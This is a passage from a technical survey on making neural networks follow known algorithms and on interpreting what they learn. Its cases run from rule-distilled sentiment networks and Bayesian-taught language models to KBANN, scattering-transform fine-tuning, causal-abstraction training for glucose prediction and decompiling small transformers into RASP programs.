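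Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, ran the published code again with 100 random seeds. They had good reason to. In a simpler setting, the ordinary network's accuracy ranged from 83.5% to 87.2% depending on the seed alone, a wider spread than any of the reported gains. The averages tell a different story:

| Version | All test sentences (%) | "A but B" sentences (%) |
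|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 87.66 | 80.25 |
| Student, trained with the rule | 87.97 | 82.17 |
| Ordinary network, rule applied at test time | 88.73 | 89.56 |
| Student, rule applied at test time | 88.77 | 89.13 |

The test set has about 210 sentences with "but". Training with the rule corrected the network's output on about four of them on average, while applying the rule after training corrected about twenty. The rule works well on this dataset, but the network learned very little of it from training.

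A second measurement supports this. Krishna and colleagues computed how far each network's predictions on these sentences were from the versions corrected by the rule. The average distance was 0.27 for an ordinary network and 0.26 for a student. It was 0.13 for a network that was trained without the rule but built on ELMo, a language model pretrained on ordinary text.

Hu and colleagues' other experiment, on finding names of people and organisations in text, had already given a similar result. The F1 score, which penalises both missed names and false alarms, was 89.55 without rules, 89.93 for the student and 91.18 for the teacher.

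The loss is unlikely to have determined how the network handles "but" sentences, because the teacher's prediction for B, the clause after "but", comes from the student. If the student misclassifies "the plot is dull", the mistake carries over into the teacher's targets. The rule requires the network's answer for the whole sentence to agree with its own answer for B, and "but" sentences make up only about a ninth of the data. Hu and colleagues hoped to make networks less opaque, but their experiments measured only task performance. Krishna and colleagues' crowdsourced ratings don't measure a network's legibility either, since the workers judged the sentiment of sentences.

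### Teaching a language model to guess like a Bayesian

A Bayesian model is a more demanding target, because its answers depend on a chain of intermediate beliefs. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had an assistant recommend flights to a simulated user over five rounds. Each round offered three flights that differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The assistant recommended one and then learned which one the user chose, but it never saw the user's preferences directly.

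The ideal assistant starts by treating all 624 possible users as equally likely, and applies Bayes' rule after each choice:

$$P(\text{user} \mid \text{choices so far}) \;\propto\; P(\text{latest choice} \mid \text{user}) \times P(\text{user} \mid \text{earlier choices})$$

For example, if the user picks a $750 nonstop flight over a $100 flight with two stops, the assistant rules out the possibility that the user cares only about a low price.

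Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three language models on this assistant's recommendations, including the wrong ones. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on recommendations that always matched the user's choice. The table shows the percentage of correct recommendations after five rounds. Guessing would get 33%.

| Model | Original | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian assistant |
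|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38 | 62 | 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 53 | 68 |

The Bayesian assistant is only 58% accurate after one round and 81% after five, but training on its guesses worked better than training on the right answers. This is probably because the right answer in an early round depends on preferences that nobody could know yet, while the assistant's guess depends only on what the model has seen. The fine-tuned models agreed with the assistant about 80% of the time, and some of the skill transferred to recommending hotels and shopping for real products.

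In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) transferred a Bayesian model's prior (its starting assumptions) to a neural network, instead of the model's answers. They drew many small artificial languages from the prior and adjusted the network's initial weights until it could learn such languages from few examples. This training also scores only the network's predictions, so it does not directly constrain how the network stores the prior.

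### Looking inside the flight models

Qiu and colleagues' experiments measured behaviour. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of the same models, mainly Gemma, to find out whether they represent the assistant's beliefs and whether the recommendations depend on those beliefs.

The researchers decoded the beliefs by training linear readouts to predict the assistant's probabilities for each of the user's preferences from the model's activations. To test whether these beliefs affected the model's recommendations, they averaged the activations from the 500 conversations in which the assistant was most confident about one preference, such as a liking for low prices. They then mixed this average into the model's activations in a new conversation and checked whether its recommendation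 changed exactly when the assistant's would. A model unaffected by the change would score about 0.5.

| Measure | Trained on the Bayesian assistant | Trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same recommendation as the assistant | 84% | 69% |
| Error of the decoded beliefs (0 is perfect) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Response to an inserted belief | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Same recommendation, when the assistant's own formula uses the decoded beliefs | 86% | 78% |

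A readout that treated every preference as equally likely would have an error of at least 0.62. Inserting a random vector of the same size barely changed the first model's answers. So training on outputs alone gave the first model something like the assistant's beliefs, and the model uses them.

The model trained on correct answers is more instructive. Its activations contain a fair amount of information about the user's preferences, and applying the assistant's formula to that information produces better recommendations than the model does. Judged by its outputs alone, the model just looks like a worse Bayesian. This interpretation is somewhat tentative because Tsvilodub and colleagues chose where to insert the beliefs to suit the other model, and this model may use its beliefs at different layers or positions.

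Even the better model differs from the assistant in some respects. It gives its chosen flight an average probability of 74%, compared with the assistant's 46%. This is unsurprising, because the training data contained the assistant's picks but not its probabilities, which Hinton and colleagues' form of distillation would have included. Changing the activations at one position in one layer had no effect, so the belief isn't stored in any single place. The model also doesn't seem to update round by round. When the researchers blocked all attention except what such updating needs, agreement with the assistant fell from 84% to 56%. When they allowed only the attention needed to gather all the evidence at once, agreement fell to 68%. Neither process describes the model well, but the assistant's round-by-round updating describes it less well than gathering the evidence at once.

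### What to infer from matching answers

The flight models learned some of the assistant's internal variables, while the sentiment networks hardly learned their rule, although both kinds of training used only outputs. I suspect the tasks explain much of the difference. Recommending a flight in round five is hard without some summary of what the user likes, so a network that gives good answers has probably built one. A sentiment network, however, can classify most reviews correctly without treating "but" as special.

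Agreement with an algorithm is better evidence that a network follows it when few other methods could produce the same outputs. For example, accuracy on sentences containing "but" is much better evidence that a network learned the rule than overall accuracy on film reviews. Errors can also be evidence. When the Bayesian-trained model disagreed with the assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to the assistant's last choice, as a slightly noisy version of the same calculation would.

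Output agreement can't show whether a network has a wrong belief or uses a right belief badly. It also doesn't justify predictions about the effects of intervening on the network. A tree with high fidelity for ordinary patients may be enough for a doctor who wants to predict the network's output for one of them. But an engineer who wants to correct one of the tree's questions inside the network needs to know that some part of the network computes the answer to it, and a fidelity of 0.90, or even 1, gives no reason to expect that. Interchange interventions could test whether such a part exists, with the tree as the causal model and each question as a variable, but nobody seems to have tried this on a tree-regularised network.

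## Studies on real data where the algorithm is only roughly right

Training a network to follow a known algorithm is much easier to justify when the algorithm only partly fits the data. If the algorithm is correct, as with sorting or parity, running it directly takes less compute and is more reliable and easier to understand, so training a network is hard to justify except as research into training methods. But an expert may know most of what matters and not the exceptions, and training on examples can then correct the expert's rules. The hope is that people can still read the corrected network as an amended version of the algorithm.

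Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, argued that complete and correct rules are extremely difficult to write for most real tasks. They also argued that networks trained only on examples need many of them and are hard to interpret. Their method, KBANN, writes approximate rules into a network's weights and then trains the network on examples.

### Rules for recognising DNA sequences

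One of their tasks was to recognise promoters, short stretches of bacterial DNA that come just before a gene. Each example is a string of 57 letters (A, C, G or T), and the dataset has 53 promoters and 53 other strings. The rules, which came from the biological literature, require particular letters in two regions where an enzyme attaches, about 10 and 35 positions before the gene. They also require a "conformation" pattern meant to capture the twist of the DNA.

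These rules reject all 106 examples, so they do no better than guessing. They require exact matches to patterns that real promoters only approximate. In one pattern, each of three required letters appears in about 85% of promoters. If the letters vary independently, only about 61% of promoters have all three, and the rules require several such matches at once.

KBANN gives each conclusion in the rules its own unit. The unit receives a weight of 4 from every required condition and −4 from every forbidden one, and its threshold is 4(P − ½), where P is the number of required conditions. For example, the unit for the rule "A if B, C and D, but not E" has a threshold of 10. When the rule is satisfied, the input is 12, and the logistic function turns the excess of 2 into an activation of 0.88. If any condition fails, the input is at most 8 and the activation at most 0.12. KBANN then adds connections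 with weights near zero from the other inputs, so that training can use letters the rules don't mention.

The refined network did much better than the rules. When Towell and Shavlik trained on 105 examples and tested on the one left out, KBANN got 4 of the 106 wrong and an ordinary network got 8 wrong, according to Vidal, in *Combining Inductive and Analytical Learning*. (These counts are slightly generous to both, because an example counted as wrong only if the majority of eleven repetitions got it wrong.)

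The second task was to find splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts superfluous DNA out of a sequence. The rules alone classified 61% of these examples correctly, mostly by labelling them as neither type of junction. With few training examples, KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points below the ordinary network's on both tasks. With the largest training sets, it was still about four points lower on promoters, where there were only 80 examples, but two points higher on splice junctions, where thousands were available. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the rules may have kept the network from learning a solution very different from the one they encoded.

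Networks with the same units and connections as KBANN's promoter network, but with random weights, generalised worse, so the layout derived from the rules can't explain all of KBANN's advantage.

Some errors in the starting rules can also prevent a network from learning. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, used an artificial task in which an object belongs to a class if exactly two of six conditions hold. They started networks from 15 altered versions of this rule. With seven of them, the network couldn't learn even its training examples. Replacing a single correct condition with an irrelevant one could cause this failure. An ordinary network with random starting weights reliably learned the task when trained on 47% of all possible objects.

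### Reading the rules back out

The same 1993 paper describes how to turn the trained network back into rules. The method assumes that training doesn't change what each unit stands for, so a unit called "minus-35" can keep its name. Towell and Shavlik report that the meanings were usually quite stable in the networks they examined, but acknowledge that this may not hold in general.

For each unit, the method groups incoming weights of similar size, replaces each with its group's average, and drops groups that can't affect the outcome. Suppose a unit has a threshold of 11, three incoming weights of 6.1 and four of 1.1. One large weight plus all the small ones comes to 10.5, which is below the threshold, but two large weights alone come to 12.2, which is above it. The small weights therefore never affect the outcome, and the unit becomes the rule "at least two of these three conditions".

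The extracted rules were looser than the original ones. One original rule required all six letters of CTTGAC, while one extracted rule accepts any three of five specified letters in the same region. The conformation rules disappeared, and two other learning systems also made little use of them. Towell and Shavlik took this as evidence that conformation matters less than biologists had proposed. The legible network thus helped people learn about the biology as well as about the network itself.

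On training examples, the extracted rules gave the same answer as the network 99% of the time for promoters and 93% for splice junctions. But when the network was wrong, they gave the same answer only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for splice junctions, so someone studying a particular mistake would usually find that the rules don't make it. The extracted rules were compact, with about as many conditions as the original rules, while the promoter network had about 3,000 connections. Towell and Shavlik judged readability by these counts and by looking at the rules, and did not test it on readers.

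KBANN also had an optional penalty for moving away from the rules:

$$\lambda \sum_i \frac{(\omega_i - \omega_i^{\text{start}})^2}{1 + (\omega_i - \omega_i^{\text{start}})^2}$$

The penalty's main purpose was to make trained networks easier to interpret, but Towell and Shavlik didn't use it in their 1994 experiments. No weight can add more than λ to the penalty, however far it moves. This limit would suit a rule set with a few badly wrong rules, because training could rewrite those and leave the rest alone.

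### A network that starts as a scattering transform

The penalty in Zhang and colleagues' texture study of October 2026, $\lambda\lVert\Theta-\Theta_0\rVert^2$, is simpler and has no such cap. The classical routine that their starting weights $\Theta_0$ perform is the scattering transform. It is built from wavelets, which are small patches of ripples, each with a particular width and direction. The transform works as follows:

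1. Slide each wavelet over the image and record how strongly every place matches it.
2. Keep the size of each response and discard its sign.
3. Apply wider wavelets to these maps of responses, and again keep only the sizes.
4. Average every map over a large area.

For a path through two wavelets, $\psi_1$ and then $\psi_2$, the result is

$$S(x) = \big|\,|x * \psi_1| * \psi_2\,\big| * \phi$$

where $*$ means sliding a filter over an image and $\phi$ does the averaging.

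The second step is necessary because rises and falls would otherwise cancel. For example, a filter that subtracts each pixel from the next turns the row 5, 9, 5, 9, 5 into 4, −4, 4, −4. These values average 0, as they would for a flat row, but their sizes average 4, which distinguishes the stripes from a flat row. The third step detects how these responses are arranged, so it can distinguish two fabrics that have the same total amount of fine striping if the stripes in one are gathered into broad bands.

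Averages suit textures because the position of a particular thread or pebble doesn't matter. Zhang and colleagues treat an image as one sample from a random process, such as the one that produces gravel, and they assume that the properties of this process differ between classes. If the image is large enough, its averages estimate those properties. Real photographs, with their objects, shadows and changes of scale, meet these assumptions only roughly, which is the reason for fine-tuning.

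The trainable version is a convolutional network with 4 to 6 blocks. At the start, every filter reads a single map from the previous block. The network also has weights that can mix several maps, but these start at zero. Training first adjusts only a linear classifier on top, then everything together, with the penalty applied to the filters. (The main text squares the distance in the penalty, but the training objective in the appendix doesn't.)

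### What the bound says about distance

Zhang and colleagues justify the penalty with a bound on the error rate for new images. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network within distance $R$ of $\Theta_0$ satisfies

$$\text{error} \;\le\; \widehat{R}_\gamma + 4\sqrt{\frac{R^2\,h\ln(4dh)/\tau^2 + \ln(6M/\delta)}{M-1}}$$

$\widehat{R}_\gamma$ is the share of training images on which the correct class does not beat every other class by more than a margin γ. $M$ is the number of training images, $d$ the number of weight matrices and $h$ their largest dimension. The number τ measures stability, in that changing each weight matrix by at most τ must change every output by less than γ/4.

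The proof adds random noise to the weights and compares two equally wide distributions of noisy networks, one centred on $\Theta_0$ and the other on the trained weights. The further apart the centres are, the more the trained network must have learned from its particular training images, and the larger the gap between training and test error can be. A given distance matters less when the distributions are wider, but τ limits their width because the noise must be too small to change the network's answers.

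For a fixed τ, the bound on the gap is therefore roughly proportional to the distance moved and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images. But in Zhang and colleagues' stability result for scattering, τ shrinks as $R$ grows. When τ is small and the paths have four filters, doubling $R$ from 1 to 2 makes $R/\tau$ about 6.75 times as large.

The bound is also far too large to guarantee anything. Even under the generous assumptions that $R$ and τ are both 1 and that there are six matrices no larger than 100 by 100, the square-root term is about 2 for the 3,008 training images in one of the datasets, while an error rate can't exceed 1. Zhang and colleagues say they use the bound as a design principle, not as a certificate.

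The bound holds for any $\Theta_0$ chosen without looking at the training data, whether it encodes a sensible algorithm or is just random weights. A good algorithm helps if it means that an accurate network lies close to $\Theta_0$, and only experiments can show whether one does.

### Accuracy on four datasets

Zhang and colleagues used SuroTex, a collection of textures; DTD, 47 classes of more varied textures; EuroSAT, satellite images labelled by land use; and MINC-2500, photographs of materials in ordinary settings. MINC-2500 is the least like a pure texture dataset.

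They compared the fine-tuned network with three baselines: the same architecture with random starting weights, the fixed scattering transform with only its classifier trained, and ScatNet B.A., an earlier design that keeps the wavelets fixed but learns how to combine their outputs. The table gives the percentage of test images each model classified correctly after training on the smallest and largest training sets, averaged over at least three runs.

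| Dataset | Training data used | Random start | Fixed scattering | Fine-tuned, λ = 0 | Fine-tuned, λ = 0.1 | Fine-tuned, λ = 1 | ScatNet B.A. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuroTex | 2% | 49.0 | 34.7 | 60.1 | 59.6 | 58.9 | 55.8 |
| SuroTex | 100% | 98.8 | 94.6 | 98.9 | 98.0 | 97.6 | 99.5 |
| DTD | 10% | 11.1 | 17.2 | 19.3 | 19.3 | 19.1 | 6.9 |
| DTD | 100% | 34.1 | 35.4 | 43.3 | 42.3 | 40.8 | 21.9 |
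| EuroSAT | 0.5% | 45.4 | 27.8 | 64.8 | 64.6 | 62.8 | 43.9 |
| EuroSAT | 100% | 92.0 | 87.1 | 94.5 | 93.2 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| MINC-2500 | 0.2% | 11.9 | 9.0 | 15.6 | 15.8 | 15.5 | 15.0 |
| MINC-2500 | 100% | 55.4 | 40.6 | 57.2 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 69.6 |

With the smallest training sets, which have one to nine images per class, the fine-tuned network does best on all four datasets, although its lead over ScatNet B.A. on MINC-2500 is within the variation between runs. As with KBANN, the advantage over a random start mostly shrinks as the training set grows, falling from 19 points to 2.5 on EuroSAT. The advantage persists on DTD, but even the full DTD training set has only 64 images per class.

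On MINC-2500, ScatNet B.A. is slightly ahead of the fine-tuned network with 1% of the data, about 11 points ahead with 10%, and 12 points ahead with all of it. ScatNet B.A. never changes its wavelets, so the wavelets can't be why the fine-tuned network did worse. Learning to combine their outputs seems to matter more on this dataset, though ScatNet B.A. also has nearly four times as many parameters.

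The benefit comes mainly from the starting point, not the penalty. With λ = 0, no penalty keeps the network close to the algorithm, yet this version is usually the most accurate of the three, and when it isn't, the gap is small. On the full MINC-2500 set, λ = 1 lowers accuracy by seven points and makes the network less accurate than one that started from random weights.

The penalty narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, as the bound predicts. On full MINC-2500, the gap falls from 20.2 points with λ = 0 to 3.0 with λ = 1. But it narrows because training accuracy falls more than test accuracy, from about 77% to 53%. Test accuracy also falls, from 57% to 50%, so the network gives fewer correct answers with the penalty than without it.

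The penalty did better in Zhang and colleagues' ablations, where networks started from random weights. The penalty pulled them toward zero (ordinary weight decay), their own starting weights, or the scattering weights. Strong weight decay reduced accuracy on the full DTD set to 2.5%, barely above guessing. Pulling toward the scattering weights avoided this collapse and improved accuracy. If a network must be kept near some fixed weights, the scattering weights are a much better choice than zero.

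### Does staying close preserve the meaning?

The penalty has a stronger case as an aid to legibility, and Zhang and colleagues checked whether the trained filters were still wavelets in three ways:

- **Response to a flat patch.** A wavelet's values must sum to zero, so that it ignores uniform brightness. Filters trained from random weights failed this test. The typical fine-tuned filter came much closer to passing, but the worst ones deteriorated as the training set grew. The penalty limited the damage.
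- **Distance from the nearest wavelet.** For each filter, they found the most similar Morlet wavelet, the kind they had started with. Among filters that had moved equally far in training, those that started as wavelets were much closer to one at the end than those that started at random.
- **Change in width and direction.** With λ = 1, the best-fitting wavelets had nearly the same orientation, frequency and bandwidth as at the start. With λ = 0, they had shifted substantially on every dataset except EuroSAT.

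The penalty makes the network match the original algorithm more closely but usually lowers accuracy. Accuracy drops most on MINC-2500, the dataset the algorithm fits worst.

These tests examine filters one at a time, but the algorithm also specifies how the filters connect. In the original transform, a feature has a simple description, such as "fine vertical ripples, gathered into broad horizontal bands", because each filter takes one map as input. Once training turns on the mixing weights, a filter can receive a blend of several maps, and that description may no longer apply even if the filter is still a perfect wavelet. Zhang and colleagues didn't replace any internal values to check whether the features still play their original roles.

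How far the weights move is an imperfect measure of how much their meaning changes. In Geiger and colleagues' AND network, the single training step that fixed every failed swap moved the weights by a total distance of less than 0.1 and left all four ordinary outputs unchanged. A similarly small step in the other direction could presumably break a network's match to its algorithm, also without changing its ordinary outputs. Conversely, exchanging two hidden units along with all their connections moves the weights a long way without changing the computation. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this by matching filters before comparing them, but the penalty itself includes no such correction.

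Their stability result offers a partial guarantee by limiting how much the features can change when the weights move slightly, but the limit is loose. With 100 paths of two filters each, it allows a weight change of 0.1 to change the features by up to 2.2 times the size of the largest allowed image, while the original features are never larger than the image itself. For weight changes of practical size, only tests on the trained network can show whether the features have kept their meaning.

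*Adaptive Neural Compilation* (Bunel, Desmaison and colleagues, 2016), an earlier study with a different outcome, compiled small programs into weights and trained them to run faster on a particular kind of input, with no penalty for moving away from the original program. Depending on the task, between 12% and 84% of training runs found a faster program that still gave correct answers. The researchers could always translate the result back into ordinary code for two tasks, fetching an item from an array and swapping two items. For finding the k-th item in a linked list, they could do so in some runs, and they could then see from the code that the program would work for any k, which is the kind of understanding people hope to gain from a legible network.

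On their task of adding 1 to every number in an array, however, the researchers couldn't translate the trained network into equally fast code. The original program took 40 steps on average, the best program they could write for these inputs took 34, and the network took 16. The network was faster because it had learned to write partially to several memory cells at once, which no ordinary program can do. Its starting weights had encoded a readable program, but the training objective rewarded speed and led it to a faster solution that was not readable.

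### Predicting blood glucose

A network can also be useful when a good algorithm is already known, because people may lack the inputs or computing power to run the algorithm. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* studies such a case in type 1 diabetes. Simulators of the body's glucose and insulin already exist, but they may be too slow for an insulin pump, and they need dozens of patient-specific constants that are expensive to measure.

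Esponera and Cinà used IIT, which penalises a network when its response to swapped activations differs from the causal model's. Their causal model was an open-source version of a simulator that US regulators accept as a substitute for some preclinical trials. It has 13 variables. Glucose passes from the stomach through the intestine into the blood and tissues, while injected insulin passes from under the skin into the blood and liver. The simulator advances in small time steps, which Esponera and Cinà compressed into one. This created two loops, one between glucose in the blood and glucose in the tissues, and one between insulin in the blood and insulin in the liver. They removed the loops by deleting terms from the equations.

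The network had one small module for each variable, connected as in the causal graph. It received 20 numbers: nine glucose readings from before breakfast, nine measures of the patient's state, the insulin dose and the amount of carbohydrate. It did not receive the 51 constants. The matching loss had a weight of 0.75 and the task loss 0.25.

All the patients were simulated. The researchers generated 200 for training and validation, and tested on the simulator's 30 standard patients. The table gives the average error in mg/dL over ten runs, with the standard deviation between runs. Glucose in people with diabetes typically ranges from 40 to 400 mg/dL.

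| Minutes after breakfast | Ordinary training | IIT |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12.9 ± 2.9 | 12.0 ± 1.7 |
| 45 | 17.6 ± 1.8 | 17.0 ± 2.3 |
| 60 | 23.3 ± 5.1 | 22.0 ± 2.9 |
| 120 | 19.4 ± 3.5 | 19.0 ± 1.6 |

IIT did slightly better each time, but the differences are smaller than the variation between runs, and the researchers didn't test their significance. (The text also describes reductions of about 16 and 23 mg/dL at the two shortest times. The tabulated results show that these are roughly the sizes of the errors themselves, measured as root mean squares, and not reductions.)

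With the original simulator, including its loops, the results were mixed. IIT improved the predictions of the network with large modules at all four times, but worsened those of a version with smaller modules at 45, 60 and 120 minutes. A network whose modules had no connections between them had lower average errors than the large causally connected one at all four times, and at all but the last this was true with or without IIT. This is some evidence against the idea that causal structure improves prediction, although the researchers note that the unconnected network tended to predict similar values for everyone.

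Splitting the matching loss by variable may be more useful because it could show which parts of the physiology the network has failed to learn. At 30 minutes, the largest errors after swaps were for glucose in the blood and tissues, which have the most complicated equations. But nine of the twelve reported variables had the same average error, 1.21 mg/dL, possibly because swapping them barely changed either model's prediction. In that case, a low error is weak evidence that the network represents them. There are also no scores from an ordinarily trained network for comparison.

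The study also doesn't test what happens when the causal model is wrong about the patients. Deleting terms made the model less realistic, but the same amended simulator also produced the glucose values that the network had to predict. Esponera and Cinà suggest filling this gap by deliberately putting errors into the causal model and by testing on records from real patients.

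## Comparisons with networks given no reference algorithm

Training a network to follow a known algorithm takes extra work and sometimes reduces accuracy, so its value depends on what the network would have learned without it. If ordinary training already produces a short, readable algorithm, researchers can work out that algorithm afterwards instead. They can also try to make a network readable without specifying how it should solve the task, for instance by removing most of its connections.

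### Two ways to add on a clock

Networks given no reference algorithm can solve the same task with different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. The networks they analysed most closely represent the numbers as internal vectors arranged around a circle, but they use the circle in two different ways.

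With 12 in place of 59, the sum 10 + 3 leaves a remainder of 1. The two algorithms get there as follows:

- **Clock** adds the angles. The 10 is at 300° and the 3 is at 90°, which makes 390°, or 30° after a full turn. The 1 is at 30°.
- **Pizza** finds the point halfway between the 10 and the 3, which is near the centre, in the direction of 15°. Every pair that adds up to 1 has its halfway point on the same line through the centre, running from 15° to 195°. Pairs that add up to 2 share a line at 30°, and so on, so the network only has to work out which line the point is on.

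Pizza fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the point halfway between 2 and 8, but the answers are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite ones give a weak signal. The networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. In one Pizza network, accuracy was 32.8% with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

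The same weakness makes it possible to tell the algorithms apart. The score that each gives to a possible answer $c$ is

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad\quad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

where $w$ is the angle between consecutive numbers. Pizza's extra factor shrinks toward zero as $a$ and $b$ approach opposite points. In the Pizza network, the second formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from each circle, and the first only about 75%.

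A network's architecture largely determines which algorithm it learns. Clock has to multiply the coordinates of the two points, which attention can do. Pizza needs only absolute values, which feed-forward layers compute easily. Zhong and colleagues varied how much of a transformer's attention pattern was learned rather than fixed. The transformers usually learned Pizza when attention was mostly fixed and Clock when it was mostly learned. Wider networks needed more learned attention before Clock became the usual result.

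Many networks fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers with perfect validation accuracy had clearly circular vectors, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these networks' algorithms unexplained.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. In the exact form, the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In their account, each neuron responds to a group of answers that are close together on one circle, and the network picks the answer that fits the groups on all its circles. They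 found this pattern in transformers and simple feed-forward networks with one to four layers.

So the number of algorithms depends on how detailed the description is. The shared description explains why several circles help, but it omits how the two versions differ on nearly opposite numbers, which is needed to predict a network's mistakes. Anyone choosing a reference algorithm also has to decide how much detail to specify, and has to consider the architecture. Using a loss to pull a network with fixed attention toward Clock would probably cause the problem that Saldyt and Kambhampati found with Bellman–Ford, where the network had no natural place for one of the algorithm's steps.

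### Reading programs out of trained transformers

Understanding modular addition took a lot of manual analysis. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, automate much of this work for small transformers. Their method runs in the opposite direction to Tracr, starting from trained weights and ending with a program:

1. **Rewrite the network as a program.** Each route that information can take through the network becomes a separate variable. Most of these variables are expressed in terms of tokens or positions, so they are easier to read than the residual stream. The program gives exactly the same outputs as the network, provided that a fixed linear operation can replace the rescaling before each layer.
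2. **Remove lines.** Trainable gates switch off parts of the program, with a penalty for every part that stays and another for changing the network's predictions.
3. **Simplify what is left.** Where the answers allow it, standard operations such as "find the same token" or "look one place back" replace the learned matrices and feed-forward layers.

The second step is essential because the first produces enormous programs. For finding the most frequent character in a string, a network with one layer became 56 lines and a network with four layers became 16,201,616. Both then shrank to the same three lines:

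```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1    = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The first line averages the tokens over the whole input. For "abbc", ignoring the special markers, this gives 1/4 for a, 1/2 for b and 1/4 for c. The second line uses these shares as scores, so the answer is b.

The program that the network learns for sorting is less predictable. The network writes the sorted list one number at a time, and at each step it looks for the smallest number larger than the last one it wrote. Weiss and colleagues' RASP program instead ranks every number by counting the smaller ones. The tasks' different output formats may explain the difference, but imposing the ranking program would have pulled this network away from a simple method that it learns without help.

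### Generalising networks are easier to decompile

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150 tokens. The tasks comprised 11 algorithmic tasks, such as copying and sorting, and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as that brackets must be correctly nested. They counted a decompilation as successful if the program matched the network's predictions at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs. The table shows results for the network that generalised best on each task.

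| Type of task | Generalised to longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The match is looser when the networks aren't hand-picked. For each of the eight algorithmic tasks in the first group, the researchers trained ten networks that differed only in their random seed.

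| Task | Generalised, out of 10 | Decompiled, out of 10 | Different programs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit in three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs of tokens | 10 | 7 | 4 |
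| Reversing, no repeated tokens | 8 | 9 | 4 |

Of the 80 networks, 56 generalised and 56 could be decompiled into a short program. Some generalised but could not be decompiled, and a few could be decompiled but did not generalise.

Part of the association may come from the way the test works. The program has to match the network on inputs of up to 150 tokens. A network that doesn't generalise may give erratic answers on the long ones, and a short program is unlikely to reproduce those errors. The researchers repeated the test on inputs of up to 50 tokens, using six networks that were nearly perfect at those lengths but failed on longer inputs. The method could decompile three of them. The other three produced their nearly perfect answers through a computation that the method still couldn't simplify.

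A failed decompilation also doesn't prove that no short program exists. Five of the formal-language networks generalised well but relied on the rescaling in a way that a linear operation couldn't reproduce.

### What this means for imposing a program

These results weaken the case for imposing a program on a network for simple tasks. For sorting or finding the most frequent character, ordinary training reliably produces a network that generalises and can be reduced to a few lines of code. Where the outcome depends on the random seed, a researcher can train several networks, test them on long inputs and decompile one that passes. This requires no matching loss and no decision about where to store each variable.

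The case for using a reference algorithm is stronger where ordinary training fails. The three algorithmic tasks on which ordinary training produced no generalising network were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated tokens. For parity, trace supervision on the right ALTA program produced a network that worked on longer strings, so a reference algorithm can lead a network to a solution that training on answers doesn't find.

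All of this evidence comes from networks with at most four layers, each trained on a single task. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be written as a short RASP program, though it might contain short programs for particular tasks.

A network may be unnecessary if the goal is only a readable program. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) search directly for programs in C-RASP, the counting version of RASP, using strings labelled as correct or incorrect. They also translate the programs into a language that existing automatic checkers support, so they can test, for example, whether two programs accept the same strings. Finding and checking a program took at most 300 seconds per benchmark. Direct search is a strong baseline for any method that trains a network on a small, well-defined task, but it doesn't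 help with inputs such as photographs, for which nobody can write a short program over symbols.

### Transformers that convert exactly into Python

Instead of hoping that a network will turn out to be a program, researchers can restrict training to networks that are. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, designed a transformer with these restrictions:

- The residual stream consists of separate, named variables, and each component writes its result to a new one.
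- An attention head that copies information reads a fixed choice of variables and attends to exactly one position. Other heads can count matches.
- A feed-forward layer is a lookup table with a small number of input variables.

Each choice, such as which variable a head reads, starts as a probability distribution over the options. Training gradually sharpens these distributions, and at the end the most likely option becomes permanent. The resulting network can be converted into a Python program that behaves identically.

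| Task | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Reversing a string | 99.79 |
| Histogram | 100.0 |
| Double-histogram | 98.40 |
| Sorting | 99.83 |
| Order of frequency | 75.69 |
| Nested brackets, one kind | 99.30 |
| Nested brackets, two kinds | 99.09 |

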